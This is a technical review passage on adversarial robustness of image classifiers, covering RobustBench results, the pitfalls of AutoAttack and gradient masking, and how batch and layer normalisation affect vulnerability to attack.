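RobustBench provides a check on this explanation because it lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for a network alongside its AutoAttack result. Among the single, unmodified networks on the CIFAR-10 list, the largest gap between the two figures is 0.13 points. Gaps of 2 points or more occur only where someone has added a component. The table shows four such components added to adversarially trained networks, tested with l∞ attacks at ε = 8/255.

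| Addition | Data | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with that average, which flattens the gradient there. Attacks that used BPDA to get past the flat parts removed the whole gain in robustness on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The stable neural ODE adds a block that is meant to pull nearby inputs towards the same state. Adversarial images made for the original network fooled the modified one more often than direct attacks did. In all four cases, the modified network scored 1 to 5 points higher than the original under AutoAttack, but lower under a better attack.

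Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack, but there is no useful lower bound on its robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network trained for verification that scores 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack and is proved robust on 32.24 per cent of images, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, it classifies only 44.73 per cent of clean images correctly.

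### The best robust accuracy so far

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench list as of April 2026, again with an l∞ budget of 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network. Together they determine the parameter count.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated training images | No attack | AutoAttack |
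|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 | none | 86.10 | 58.09 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 46 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |

The top two networks come from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study of how robustness grows with network size, data and computation. The larger network has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller one but is only 2 points more robust. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report that training the larger one took 1.43 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also cite the 2024 study's conclusion that more computation with current methods is unlikely to make networks as robust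 as humans.

MeanSparse seemed to take the record later in 2024, but the BPDA attack removed its gain. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first in April 2026.

Progress on ImageNet has also depended on larger networks and details of their design. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small architectural changes made a considerable difference. The most important was to replace the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutions. The 30 ImageNet networks from RobustBench analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) have an average robust accuracy of 46.69 per cent with an l∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues scored 56.12 per cent.

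### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a defended network's accuracy on clean images but not that of an ordinary network. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 RobustBench networks in four threat models. One comparison used the best ordinary classifier on record for each dataset, whatever its design. Another used a published accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training. Bunzel found exact matches for 90 networks and used a similar architecture for another 94. The table gives averages, with gaps in percentage points.

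| Threat model | Networks | No attack | AutoAttack | Gap to best classifier | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

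The gap to the best classifier overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because that classifier may also have a better architecture or more training data. Comparison with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture is fairer but still imprecise, since the accuracies come from different teams with different training methods. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses an ordinary accuracy of 96.0 per cent, while the ordinary network of that design on RobustBench has 94.78 per cent. For WideResNet-70-16, the reference is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably makes the gap look too small.

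Bunzel describes all 186 networks as adversarially trained, but the CIFAR-10 set contains as many networks as the whole RobustBench list, excluding the list's one ordinary network. That list includes CURE, JARN and other defences, four of which have less than 2 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. The averages therefore describe published defences in general better than adversarial training.

The most robust networks lose less accuracy on clean images, at least on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust average 93.65 per cent there, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94 per cent, 13.06 points below the best ordinary classifier. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can recover some accuracy. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind, correctly classifies 95.19 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71 per cent under the strongest attack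 reported.

### What a fair comparison requires

To show that a regulariser or new layer helps, researchers need to train the same network with and without it, using the same data, perturbation budget and amount of computation. They then need to test both versions with AutoAttack or a stronger attack designed for that regulariser or layer.

Differences in network size or training data can exceed the effect of a new defence. RobustBench lists two networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained with 100 million generated images. The WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10 per cent and a much smaller ResNet-18 scored 58.50 per cent. Extra data had a similar effect in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), where a WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87 per cent with additional images and 57.14 per cent without them.

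Equal computation matters because a new loss term may need extra passes through the network, and the baseline could have used that computation for longer training or a stronger training attack. Both versions also need comparable tuning and several training runs if the claimed gain is only a point or two. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy's combination of adversarial training and a κ penalty does not meet this standard, because they attacked it only with FGSM.

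RobustBench argues that a fixed set of attacks can measure robustness accurately if the networks meet certain restrictions, while adaptive attacks take too long to standardise. The results for MeanSparse suggest that an added component can cause AutoAttack to overestimate robustness, even for networks that RobustBench lists. A designer who adds a component to a network therefore needs to test it with an adaptive attack as well.

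### A plug-in module as a test case

Gonçalves and colleagues' method, activation amplification and attenuation (A3), comes close to meeting this standard. A3 is a small module that rescales the channels in a late layer of the network. It uses a learned mask to divide the channels into two groups. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ is the total for the channels in the mask, the module computes

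f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

At test time, the module multiplies the channels in the mask by 1 − f and the others by f. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is 0.67, so the channels in the mask shrink to about a third of their size and the others to about two thirds. During training, the module also produces an amplified version, which multiplies the two groups by 1.67 and 1.33 respectively. Two additional loss terms push the shrunken version to classify attacked images at least as well as the amplified version, and to give similar scores to clean and attacked images.

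Gonçalves and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, using ten-step PGD with and without A3. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for an l∞ budget of 8/255, first without A3 and then with it.

| Network and training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 85.04 → 84.37 | 49.12 → 58.66 | 44.28 → 47.28 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.02 → 83.77 | 51.59 → 55.10 | 46.98 → 49.27 |
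| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 87.57 → 86.64 | 51.58 → 58.33 | 48.18 → 51.62 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 86.39 → 85.46 | 52.69 → 58.19 | 49.33 → 51.41 |

Accuracy also rises under AutoAttack, but only by 2 to 3.5 points, compared with up to 9.5 points under PGD. Two earlier modules that suppress channels raised the adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

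Gonçalves and colleagues also switched off A3 at test time in the ResNet-18 they had adversarially trained with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.56 points, to 46.72 per cent, so most of the 3-point gain came from how the network was trained. Accuracy under PGD fell by 7.1 points, so at test time the module mainly makes PGD less effective.

An adaptive attack could check whether the remaining improvement is real. For example, an attacker could prepare images with the module switched off and test them with it on. The mask formula also includes random noise, and if this stays on at test time, the attack should average over it.

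### A challenge from oscillator networks

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues claimed higher robust accuracy than any network in the RobustBench table, without using adversarial examples in training. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, builds on the network design in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). The network represents features as vectors that start at random angles. Over several steps, the image and the neighbouring vectors turn each vector. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the neighbours can correct a vector that an attack has disturbed. They first train the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images.

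On CIFAR-10, the network has 86.81 per cent accuracy on clean images. Its average robust accuracy over five training runs is 76.63 per cent at ε = 8/255. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than were used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network.

Because the network starts from random angles, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It runs two forms of Auto-PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws, and omits FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately, which left accuracy at 81.81 per cent. Square Attack does not use gradients, so they took its weaker effect as a sign that the gradients used by Auto-PGD are informative.

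Habibi and colleagues' own transfer test contradicts their headline figure. Images prepared with PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59 per cent. Its robust accuracy can be no higher than that, which is below the 73.71 per cent of the leading adversarially trained network. The transfer attack also did more damage than the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

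The results also vary sharply with the settings. When each arrow had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06 per cent and robust accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent. Two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85 and 30.13 per cent, and the paper contains no explanation for the difference. Even so, a robust accuracy of 70.59 per cent would be remarkable for a network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, since the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench without extra data reaches 58.09 per cent.

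No independent team appears to have tested the claim. The earlier oscillator networks also did well without adversarial training, scoring 58.91 and 51.56 per cent under AutoAttack with averaging, but they are not an independent check. RobustBench does not accept networks that use randomness at test time, but Habibi and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed starting state, which scored 76.81 per cent in their tests. Other researchers could attack that version with the full AutoAttack and with images prepared against similar oscillator networks, which should transfer better than images prepared against a ResNet-50.

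## Batch normalisation and adversarial vulnerability

Many of the results so far come from ResNets and WideResNets, which usually have a batch normalisation layer next to every convolution. Designers include these layers because they make deep networks easier to train and often slightly more accurate on clean images. The layers also change the gain of neighbouring layers by amounts that depend on the training data, and several teams blame them for part of the networks' sensitivity to attack.

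### One formula for training, another for testing

During training, batch normalisation handles each feature separately. If the feature has the values h₁, …, h_B across a batch of B examples, the layer computes their mean and variance,

μ = (1/B) Σᵢ hᵢ and σ² = (1/B) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)²

and replaces each value with

γ · (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

γ and β are learned parameters, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. In a convolutional network, each channel counts as one feature, and the mean and variance are computed over every position in every image of the batch. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch.

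At test time there may be only one image, so the layer uses a stored mean m and a stored variance v. These are usually moving averages from training. After each batch, m becomes (1 − τ)m + τμ for some small τ, and v changes in the same way. The formula at test time is

γ · (h − m) / √(v + c) + β

Everything except h is now fixed, so the layer only multiplies and adds. If the layer before it computes Wx + b, the two together compute

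diag(γ/σ) W x + a constant vector

where σ now stands for the stored standard deviation, √(v + c). The normaliser has folded into the weights, and the matrix that determines the layer's sensitivity is diag(γ/σ)W.

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity, γ is 1 for both features, and the stored standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. The combined matrix is then diag(1, 100), whose spectral norm and condition number κ are both 100. An orthogonality penalty on W would be zero, yet a change of 0.01 in the second feature moves the output by 1. Normalisation can also improve the conditioning. If W is diag(10, 0.1), which has a κ of 100, and its two inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the stored standard deviations are 10 and 0.1 and the combined matrix is the identity. The κ of W alone therefore doesn't determine how well conditioned a normalised layer is.

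### Why shrinking the weights changes nothing

If training multiplies W and b by a positive number s, then h, μ and σ are all multiplied by s as well, and s cancels in the formula. Once the stored statistics have caught up, the same is true at test time:

diag(γ/(sσ)) · sW = diag(γ/σ) W

Training can therefore satisfy a spectral-norm penalty like that of Yoshida and Miyato without making the network less sensitive.

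The cancellation fails only when the variance is small enough for c to matter. With c = 0.00001 and a feature variance of 1, shrinking W by a factor of 1,000 reduces the variance to 0.000001. The normaliser then multiplies by about 302 instead of 1,000, and the combined gain falls to 0.30. Shrinking the weights also affects training indirectly, because the same learning rate then changes the direction of W faster.

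A constraint can avoid the cancellation by acting on the folded matrix, diag(γ/σ)W, and clipping its singular values to the limit. In the first example, clipping diag(1, 100) at 1 gives the identity, and lowering the second γ to 0.01 achieves this. Clipping W alone would achieve little, since the statistics would adapt to the smaller weights. Limiting W and the normaliser separately is stricter than necessary. In the second example, each has a gain of 10, so the product bound is 100, but their combined gain is only 1. The designer has to repeat the clipping during training because the statistics keep changing.

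### The same networks with and without normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without batch normalisation on five datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They trained the networks themselves, except on ImageNet, where they used public pretrained networks that came without training details. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent, first without batch normalisation, then with it. The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

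| Data | Network | No attack | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 97.95 → 97.88 | 93.0 → 76.6 | 66.7 → 22.9 |
| SVHN | VGG8 | 92.60 → 94.46 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG8 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6 → 95.9 | 69 → 58 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 90.38 → 91.52 | 60.67 → 65.36 | 32.81 → 21.96 |

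Accuracy under PGD fell in every case, by 5 to 44 points. The MNIST network lost the most, although only one of its two hidden layers had a normaliser. The WideResNet lost the least, but its "without" version still had one normaliser before the final layer and relied on Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights that lets residual networks train with few or no normalisers.

The perturbation budgets were small. On the colour datasets, Galloway and colleagues measured them after rescaling the pixels, and they equate to roughly 4 levels out of 255 on SVHN, 2 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on ImageNet. PGD took 20 steps from the original image, or 100 in the MNIST test. On SVHN, doubling the step size lowered accuracy from 31.3 to 27.1 per cent without batch normalisation and from 15 to 10 per cent with it, so the smaller steps had missed some errors in both networks. The gap between the networks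 stayed at 17 points. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation.

Gradient masking would matter most in this comparison if it made the unnormalised networks look more robust than they are. Two VGG11 networks were attacked on ImageNet with larger steps to check for this. Top-1 accuracy under white-box attack was 1.2 per cent without normalisation and 0.3 per cent with it. The unnormalised network scored 58.8 per cent on adversarial images made for the normalised one. The white-box attack was far more effective than these transferred images, so the unnormalised network shows no sign of masking. The results also show that a somewhat larger perturbation defeats both networks.

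Galloway and colleagues also cite the transfer results in support of their conclusion, because the normalised VGG11 was only 42.4 per cent accurate on images made to attack the unnormalised one. Their results for deeper networks, however, favour batch normalisation. Images made for the unnormalised VGG11 were the stronger attack on every deeper network, and under that attack the normalised VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19 were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than their unnormalised counterparts. The case against batch normalisation therefore rests on the white-box results.

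Some of the difference may also arise because normalisation lets designers train deeper networks. VGG13 was the deepest VGG that the team could train on CIFAR-10 without it. With longer training, the unnormalised VGG8 scored 55.6 per cent under PGD and the unnormalised VGG13 scored 40.3 per cent. Adding normalisers to VGG8 lowered its score to 40.6 per cent, so going from 8 to 13 layers lowered the score about as much as normalisation did.

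The team also compared normalisation with weight decay on MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Weight decay | Normaliser | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.19 | 53.2 |
| No | Yes | 98.22 | 8.6 |
| Yes | No | 97.62 | 87.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 96.23 | 66.2 |

Weight decay helped both networks, but the one with the normaliser scored more than 20 points lower with or without decay. Decay could still help the normalised network because a normaliser cancels the scale of the weights only in the layer that feeds it, and not every layer fed one.

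The experiments with enlarged images also tested a claim that networks become more vulnerable as images gain pixels. Without weight decay, a linear classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 53.9 per cent at 28 by 28 pixels to about 5 per cent at 84 by 84. With decay adjusted to the image size, accuracy stayed near 52 per cent. The enlargement replaces each pixel with nine copies. A classifier can divide each weight by nine, which leaves both the score and the attacker's influence unchanged, but ordinary training does not force it to.

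### Stored statistics and attacked images

Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalising each batch destroys information about how far apart examples are. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to the stored statistics instead. An attack shifts the features, so the mean and variance stored from clean images no longer match them. To test this, they replaced the stored values with the mean and variance of the attacked batch and left the weights unchanged.

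Accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1 to 46.6 per cent for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4 to 19.0 per cent for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The gain for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was only 4 points. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 92.1 to 87.2 per cent.

These gains do not establish that the shift in statistics causes the vulnerability, because changing the statistics also changes the function that the network computes. If the attacker made the images for the network with stored statistics, the test measures how well they transfer to a different function, and almost any change to a network weakens an attack tailored to it. Using the statistics of a different, clean batch would be a useful control. If accuracy rose about as much, the match between the statistics and the attacked images could not be the reason.

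Batch statistics are also an awkward defence because the prediction for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, some of which an attacker may control. Awais and colleagues acknowledge that large batches are often unavailable at test time. They propose a replacement layer, RobustNorm, and report that it performs better than batch normalisation under attack while keeping batch normalisation's advantages in training. The five attacks in their test of batch statistics all follow gradients. A new normalisation layer could mask gradients, so it also needs testing against at least one attack that does not use them.

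Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (2023), used the geometry of normalised features to attack a network without the correct label or the network's prediction. The attacker has only the early part of the network, up to a normalised layer. After normalisation (leaving out γ and β), each of the layer's d features has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so the average squared length of the feature vector is d. If most vectors have a length close to √d, they lie near a sphere of that radius around the origin, and the point on the sphere farthest from a given vector is directly opposite it.

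The attack perturbs the image to turn its feature vector as far as possible from its original direction. It cannot start by following the gradient of the cosine of the angle, because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image, where its gradient is zero. For the first few steps, the attack therefore shortens the vector, which moves it off its original direction. The remaining steps increase the angle while keeping the change to each pixel within the budget.

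Ghose and colleagues report that this attack works on ResNets and EfficientNets trained on ImageNet, even after the later layers are retrained for another task. A company that publishes the first part of a network as a feature extractor may therefore give attackers enough to fool products built on it. Replacing the normalisers in a ResNet with Fixup made the attack largely ineffective, which is evidence that the attack exploits normalisation. Fixup networks can still be vulnerable to other attacks. In tests by Galloway and colleagues, ordinary PGD reduced a Fixup WideResNet to 20.3 per cent accuracy with a change of about 2 levels.

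### Mixing clean and attacked images in training

Adversarial training raises a separate problem if the batches contain both clean and attacked images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled standard deviation is 1.58. After normalisation, the clean values have a standard deviation of 0.63 and the attacked ones 1.26, so the next layer receives the same feature at two different scales.

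In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) used a ResNet-152 on ImageNet to test whether this harms robustness. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Normalisation | No attack | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | Batch, shared | not given | 20.9 |
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3 | 39.2 |
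| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; attacked set in use | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; clean set in use | 79.3 | not given |
| Clean and attacked | Group | 67.5 | 39.0 |

Removing the clean images from training nearly doubled accuracy under attack. Keeping them but using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, with the same convolution filters for both, also nearly doubled it. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics from one image at a time, worked equally well. The last two results show that clean images are not harmful in themselves, so the shared batch statistics probably caused the lower accuracy.

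This finding depended on the long attack. A network trained on mixed batches with an extra loss term to keep the scores for clean and attacked images similar had an accuracy of 48.8 per cent after 10 steps of PGD, but 23.0 per cent after 2,000. Accuracy also failed to level off with more steps after plain training on mixed batches with shared normalisers. It did level off after training on attacked images alone, with separate normalisers (using the set for attacked images) and with group normalisation. However, each attack aimed at one wrong class chosen at random from the other 999, which is much harder than causing any error. The figures therefore cannot be compared with AutoAttack results, and true robust accuracy is probably far lower.

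The problem also depends on the size of the perturbation. Xie and Yuille report that with a budget of 8 levels, networks trained on mixed batches with shared normalisers did withstand strong attacks, perhaps because the two groups' features then differ less.

Separate normalisers are difficult to use at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked. Using the normalisers for clean images leaves the network easy to attack, while using those for attacked images lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points. A detector that chose between them would also need to withstand an adaptive attack.

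Even when the network was trained only on attacked images, the variance of individual batches did not converge to the stored variance for some channels. When Xie and Yuille used the stored statistics for the last 10 passes through the training data, as the layers do at test time, accuracy under attack rose from 39.2 to 42.2 per cent.

Xie and Yuille also tried to convert a finished network by retraining only its normalisers. Retraining those of an adversarially trained network on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3 to 73 per cent, but retraining those of an ordinary network on attacked images left its accuracy under attack at zero. Zeise and Vlaar's 2025 workshop paper, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, also examines the separate roles of the normalisers and the rest of the network, by applying different training strategies to each. Vlaar points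 out that the normalisers typically hold less than 0.2 per cent of a network's trainable parameters. Xie and Yuille's failed conversion suggests a limit to the normalisers' influence, since retraining them could not make ordinary filters robust.

### Adversarial training without normalisers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the layers altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses an existing type of ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its features. For a unit with N incoming weights, the network uses

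Ŵᵢⱼ = g · (Wᵢⱼ − μᵢ) / (σᵢ √N)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of row i of W, and g is a fixed number. (The paper calls N the batch size, but the formula gives every row a length of g only if N is the number of weights in the row.) Multiplying W by a constant still has no effect, so a penalty on W would fail here too. But the gain no longer depends on the data, and clean and attacked images pass through the same fixed operation.

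Wang and colleagues trained on equally weighted clean and attacked images from ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255. These are the ResNet-50 results.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Both Auto-PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, batch normalisation | 59.28 | 13.57 | 7.80 | 8.46 | 6.23 |
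| TRADES, batch normalisation | 49.25 | 14.80 | 9.20 | 8.19 | 6.66 |
| NoFrost | 74.06 | 22.45 | 11.96 | 13.37 | 9.36 |

NoFrost's clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, is almost 15 points higher than that of adversarial training with normalisers. Its gain in robustness depends on the attack used. The gain is 9 points under PGD but only 3 under the last test, which the paper calls AutoAttack although it leaves out FAB and Square Attack. The abstract gives NoFrost's accuracy under PGD as 23.56 per cent, about a point above the figure in the results.

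Another result suggests that gradients are less useful against NoFrost. A version of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, left NoFrost's accuracy at 36.11 per cent, nearly 14 points higher than plain PGD did. For the other adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the comparison, accuracies under the two attacks were within about 3 points of each other. Square Attack left NoFrost's accuracy at 43.1 per cent, but it was limited to 400 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in the standard AutoAttack. The full AutoAttack and a longer run of PGD would show whether the 3-point gain is real.

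It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding mixed statistics. At this budget, Xie and Yuille found that shared normalisers could handle mixed batches. On a smaller ResNet-26, Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with a layer that normalises each image separately. Clean accuracy rose from 52.65 to 56.78 per cent, while NoFrost reached 70.13 per cent. Most of NoFrost's advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps the design of the normaliser-free network. Comparing NoFrost with batch-normalised networks trained only on attacked images would have been a stronger test, since such training removes the mixing without changing the architecture.

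### Exponential growth from layers with κ = 1

These experiments compare networks that differ in more than their normalisers. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) isolate the normaliser's effect mathematically in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. They prove that a normalised network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, and therefore has a spectral norm and a κ of 1.

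A batch is represented as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix W, then divides each column of the product by its length. The layers have no activation function, and the main proof omits mean subtraction and the constant c. The network takes the whole batch as input, so the Lipschitz constant measures how far the output batch can move relative to the change in the input batch.

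The proof compares two almost identical batches, X₀ and Y₀. The columns of X₀ are nearly parallel, so its smallest singular value, s, is tiny. Y₀ is the same except that this singular value is zero, so its columns span one fewer dimension. The distance between the two batches is s.

Normalisation tends to even out the singular values of X₀. Soleymani and colleagues measure evenness with a quantity that is 1 when all the singular values are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. They use an earlier result that a random rotation followed by normalisation raises this quantity on average by more than a fixed factor, as long as the quantity is not yet close to 1. Some rotation must do at least as well as the average, so they choose such a rotation for each layer. After enough layers, X₀ becomes a batch with no small singular values.

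The same layers cannot do this for Y₀, because multiplying by W and rescaling columns never restores a missing direction. Y₀ still has a singular value of zero at the end. The distance between a batch with a missing direction and any other batch is at least the other batch's smallest singular value, so the two outputs are a substantial distance apart although the inputs differed only by s. The deeper the network, the smaller s can be, which gives the exponential growth.

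With the constants in the proof, the largest guaranteed growth factor for two features is 16/15 per layer. At that rate, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 18 for 50 layers and 450 for 100, and the true values may be much larger.

Without c, one layer is enough to make the constant infinite. Let W be the identity and let the two columns of the batch be (1, 0) and (0, t). Normalisation turns the second column into (0, 1), but it would turn (0, −t) into (0, −1). The inputs differ by 2t and the outputs by 2, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. A positive c limits this ratio for a single layer. The theorem is more informative in that case because it describes how modest amplification can build up over many layers.

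The paper extends the result to normalisation with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. The ReLU version sets β to 2, which keeps every value positive, so the ReLU has no effect. The paper also adds a linear classifier and shows that an exponentially small perturbation can cause a misclassification. But this classifier assigns one label to the whole batch, and the perturbation may alter every example in it.

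### Whether the theorem applies at test time

A deployed network normalises each batch with stored statistics instead of the batch's own. Each layer in this linear network then multiplies by a fixed matrix, so the whole network multiplies by a single fixed matrix A. The theorem does not cover this case, but the effect is easy to calculate from its construction.

Suppose the stored statistics come from X₀, and call its output X′, so that X₀A = X′. Let v be the direction, among the features, in which X₀ has its smallest singular value s, and let u be the matching direction among the examples. Then uᵀX₀ = s·vᵀ, and multiplying both sides by A gives

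vᵀA = uᵀX′ / s

If r is the smallest singular value of X′, the right-hand side has length at least r/s. An attacker who moves a single example by a small amount along v therefore moves its output at least r/s times as far. Since r is not small and s shrinks exponentially with depth in the proof, the instability remains at test time, and the attacker no longer needs to control a batch.

The same equation also limits the gain. For n features, the columns of X′ have length 1, so no singular value of X′ exceeds √n and no direction has a gain above √n/s. With two features and s = 0.001, the limit is about 1,414 for any number of layers. In the theorem, the limit rises with depth because s shrinks as the training data come closer to missing a direction, but a real dataset has the same s however deep the network is. Soleymani and colleagues cite related work that avoids exploding gradients in linear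 networks when the batch is suitably far from missing a direction.

This calculation assumes that γ is 1 and that the stored statistics match one batch exactly. It also omits the activation function, so it doesn't give a numerical estimate for a practical ReLU network. It does give a reason to expect adversarial vulnerability in directions where the training data hardly vary. The folded matrix diag(1, 100) shows this effect in a single layer.

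Soleymani and colleagues' own experiments only partly fit this reading. In networks built as in the proof, the constructed pairs moved apart exponentially with depth, but randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs did not. Even at the 95th percentile, the ratio for the random pairs stayed nearly flat, so the instability is a property of special inputs.

They then added random noise to images for a batch-normalised ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and for small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One kind of noise changed only the singular values of the image, treated as a matrix of pixels. Other kinds changed every pixel independently or shifted whole rows or columns. At equal strength, the first kind did the least harm, as they had predicted for noise that adds no new directions.

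But the rank in the theorem is that of a matrix of examples and features, not of an image as a grid of pixels. The two are related in a convolutional network, where every patch of an image contributes to the batch statistics, but the experiment measured the rank of whole images. Rank also doesn't explain all the results. Row and column shifts did more harm than the noise in the singular values, even though the shifts often left the measures of rank unchanged or lowered them. Any network might find noise easier to tolerate when it follows the patterns already in an image.

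The comparison with unnormalised networks is better evidence that normalisation is involved. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise and then failed more abruptly than matching unnormalised networks. The ResNet-56 had no unnormalised counterpart, and none of these experiments used an adversarial attack. To test the mechanism directly, one could compare matched networks with and without normalisation under an attack that searches along the low-variance directions of the training data.

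## Layer normalisation and other per-example normalisers

At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed number. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes its statistics from the input it is processing, so the factor it scales features by varies between inputs. An attacker who changes the input also changes these statistics.

### What each normaliser averages over

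Layer, group and instance normalisation all subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, but they differ in which features share those statistics. Suppose a convolutional layer turns one image into 64 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 4,096 numbers.

| Normaliser | Numbers that share one mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Layer | All 4,096 |
| Group, with 32 groups | Two channels, 128 numbers |
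| Instance | One channel, 64 numbers |

Layer normalisation is group normalisation with a single group, and instance normalisation is group normalisation with one group per channel. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and represents each one by a vector, which layer normalisation treats separately from the others. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation is a simpler variant that divides by the square root of the average squared value without subtracting the mean. After any of these normalisations, a network usually multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned constant β.

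### The gain of layer normalisation

Let y be a vector of n features with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let **1** be the vector of n ones. Before γ and β, the output is z = (y − μ**1**)/σ. A small change δ in y moves the mean by **1**ᵀδ/n and the standard deviation by zᵀδ/n. Putting both into the formula for z gives the change in the output:

(1/σ) (I − **11**ᵀ/n − zzᵀ/n) δ

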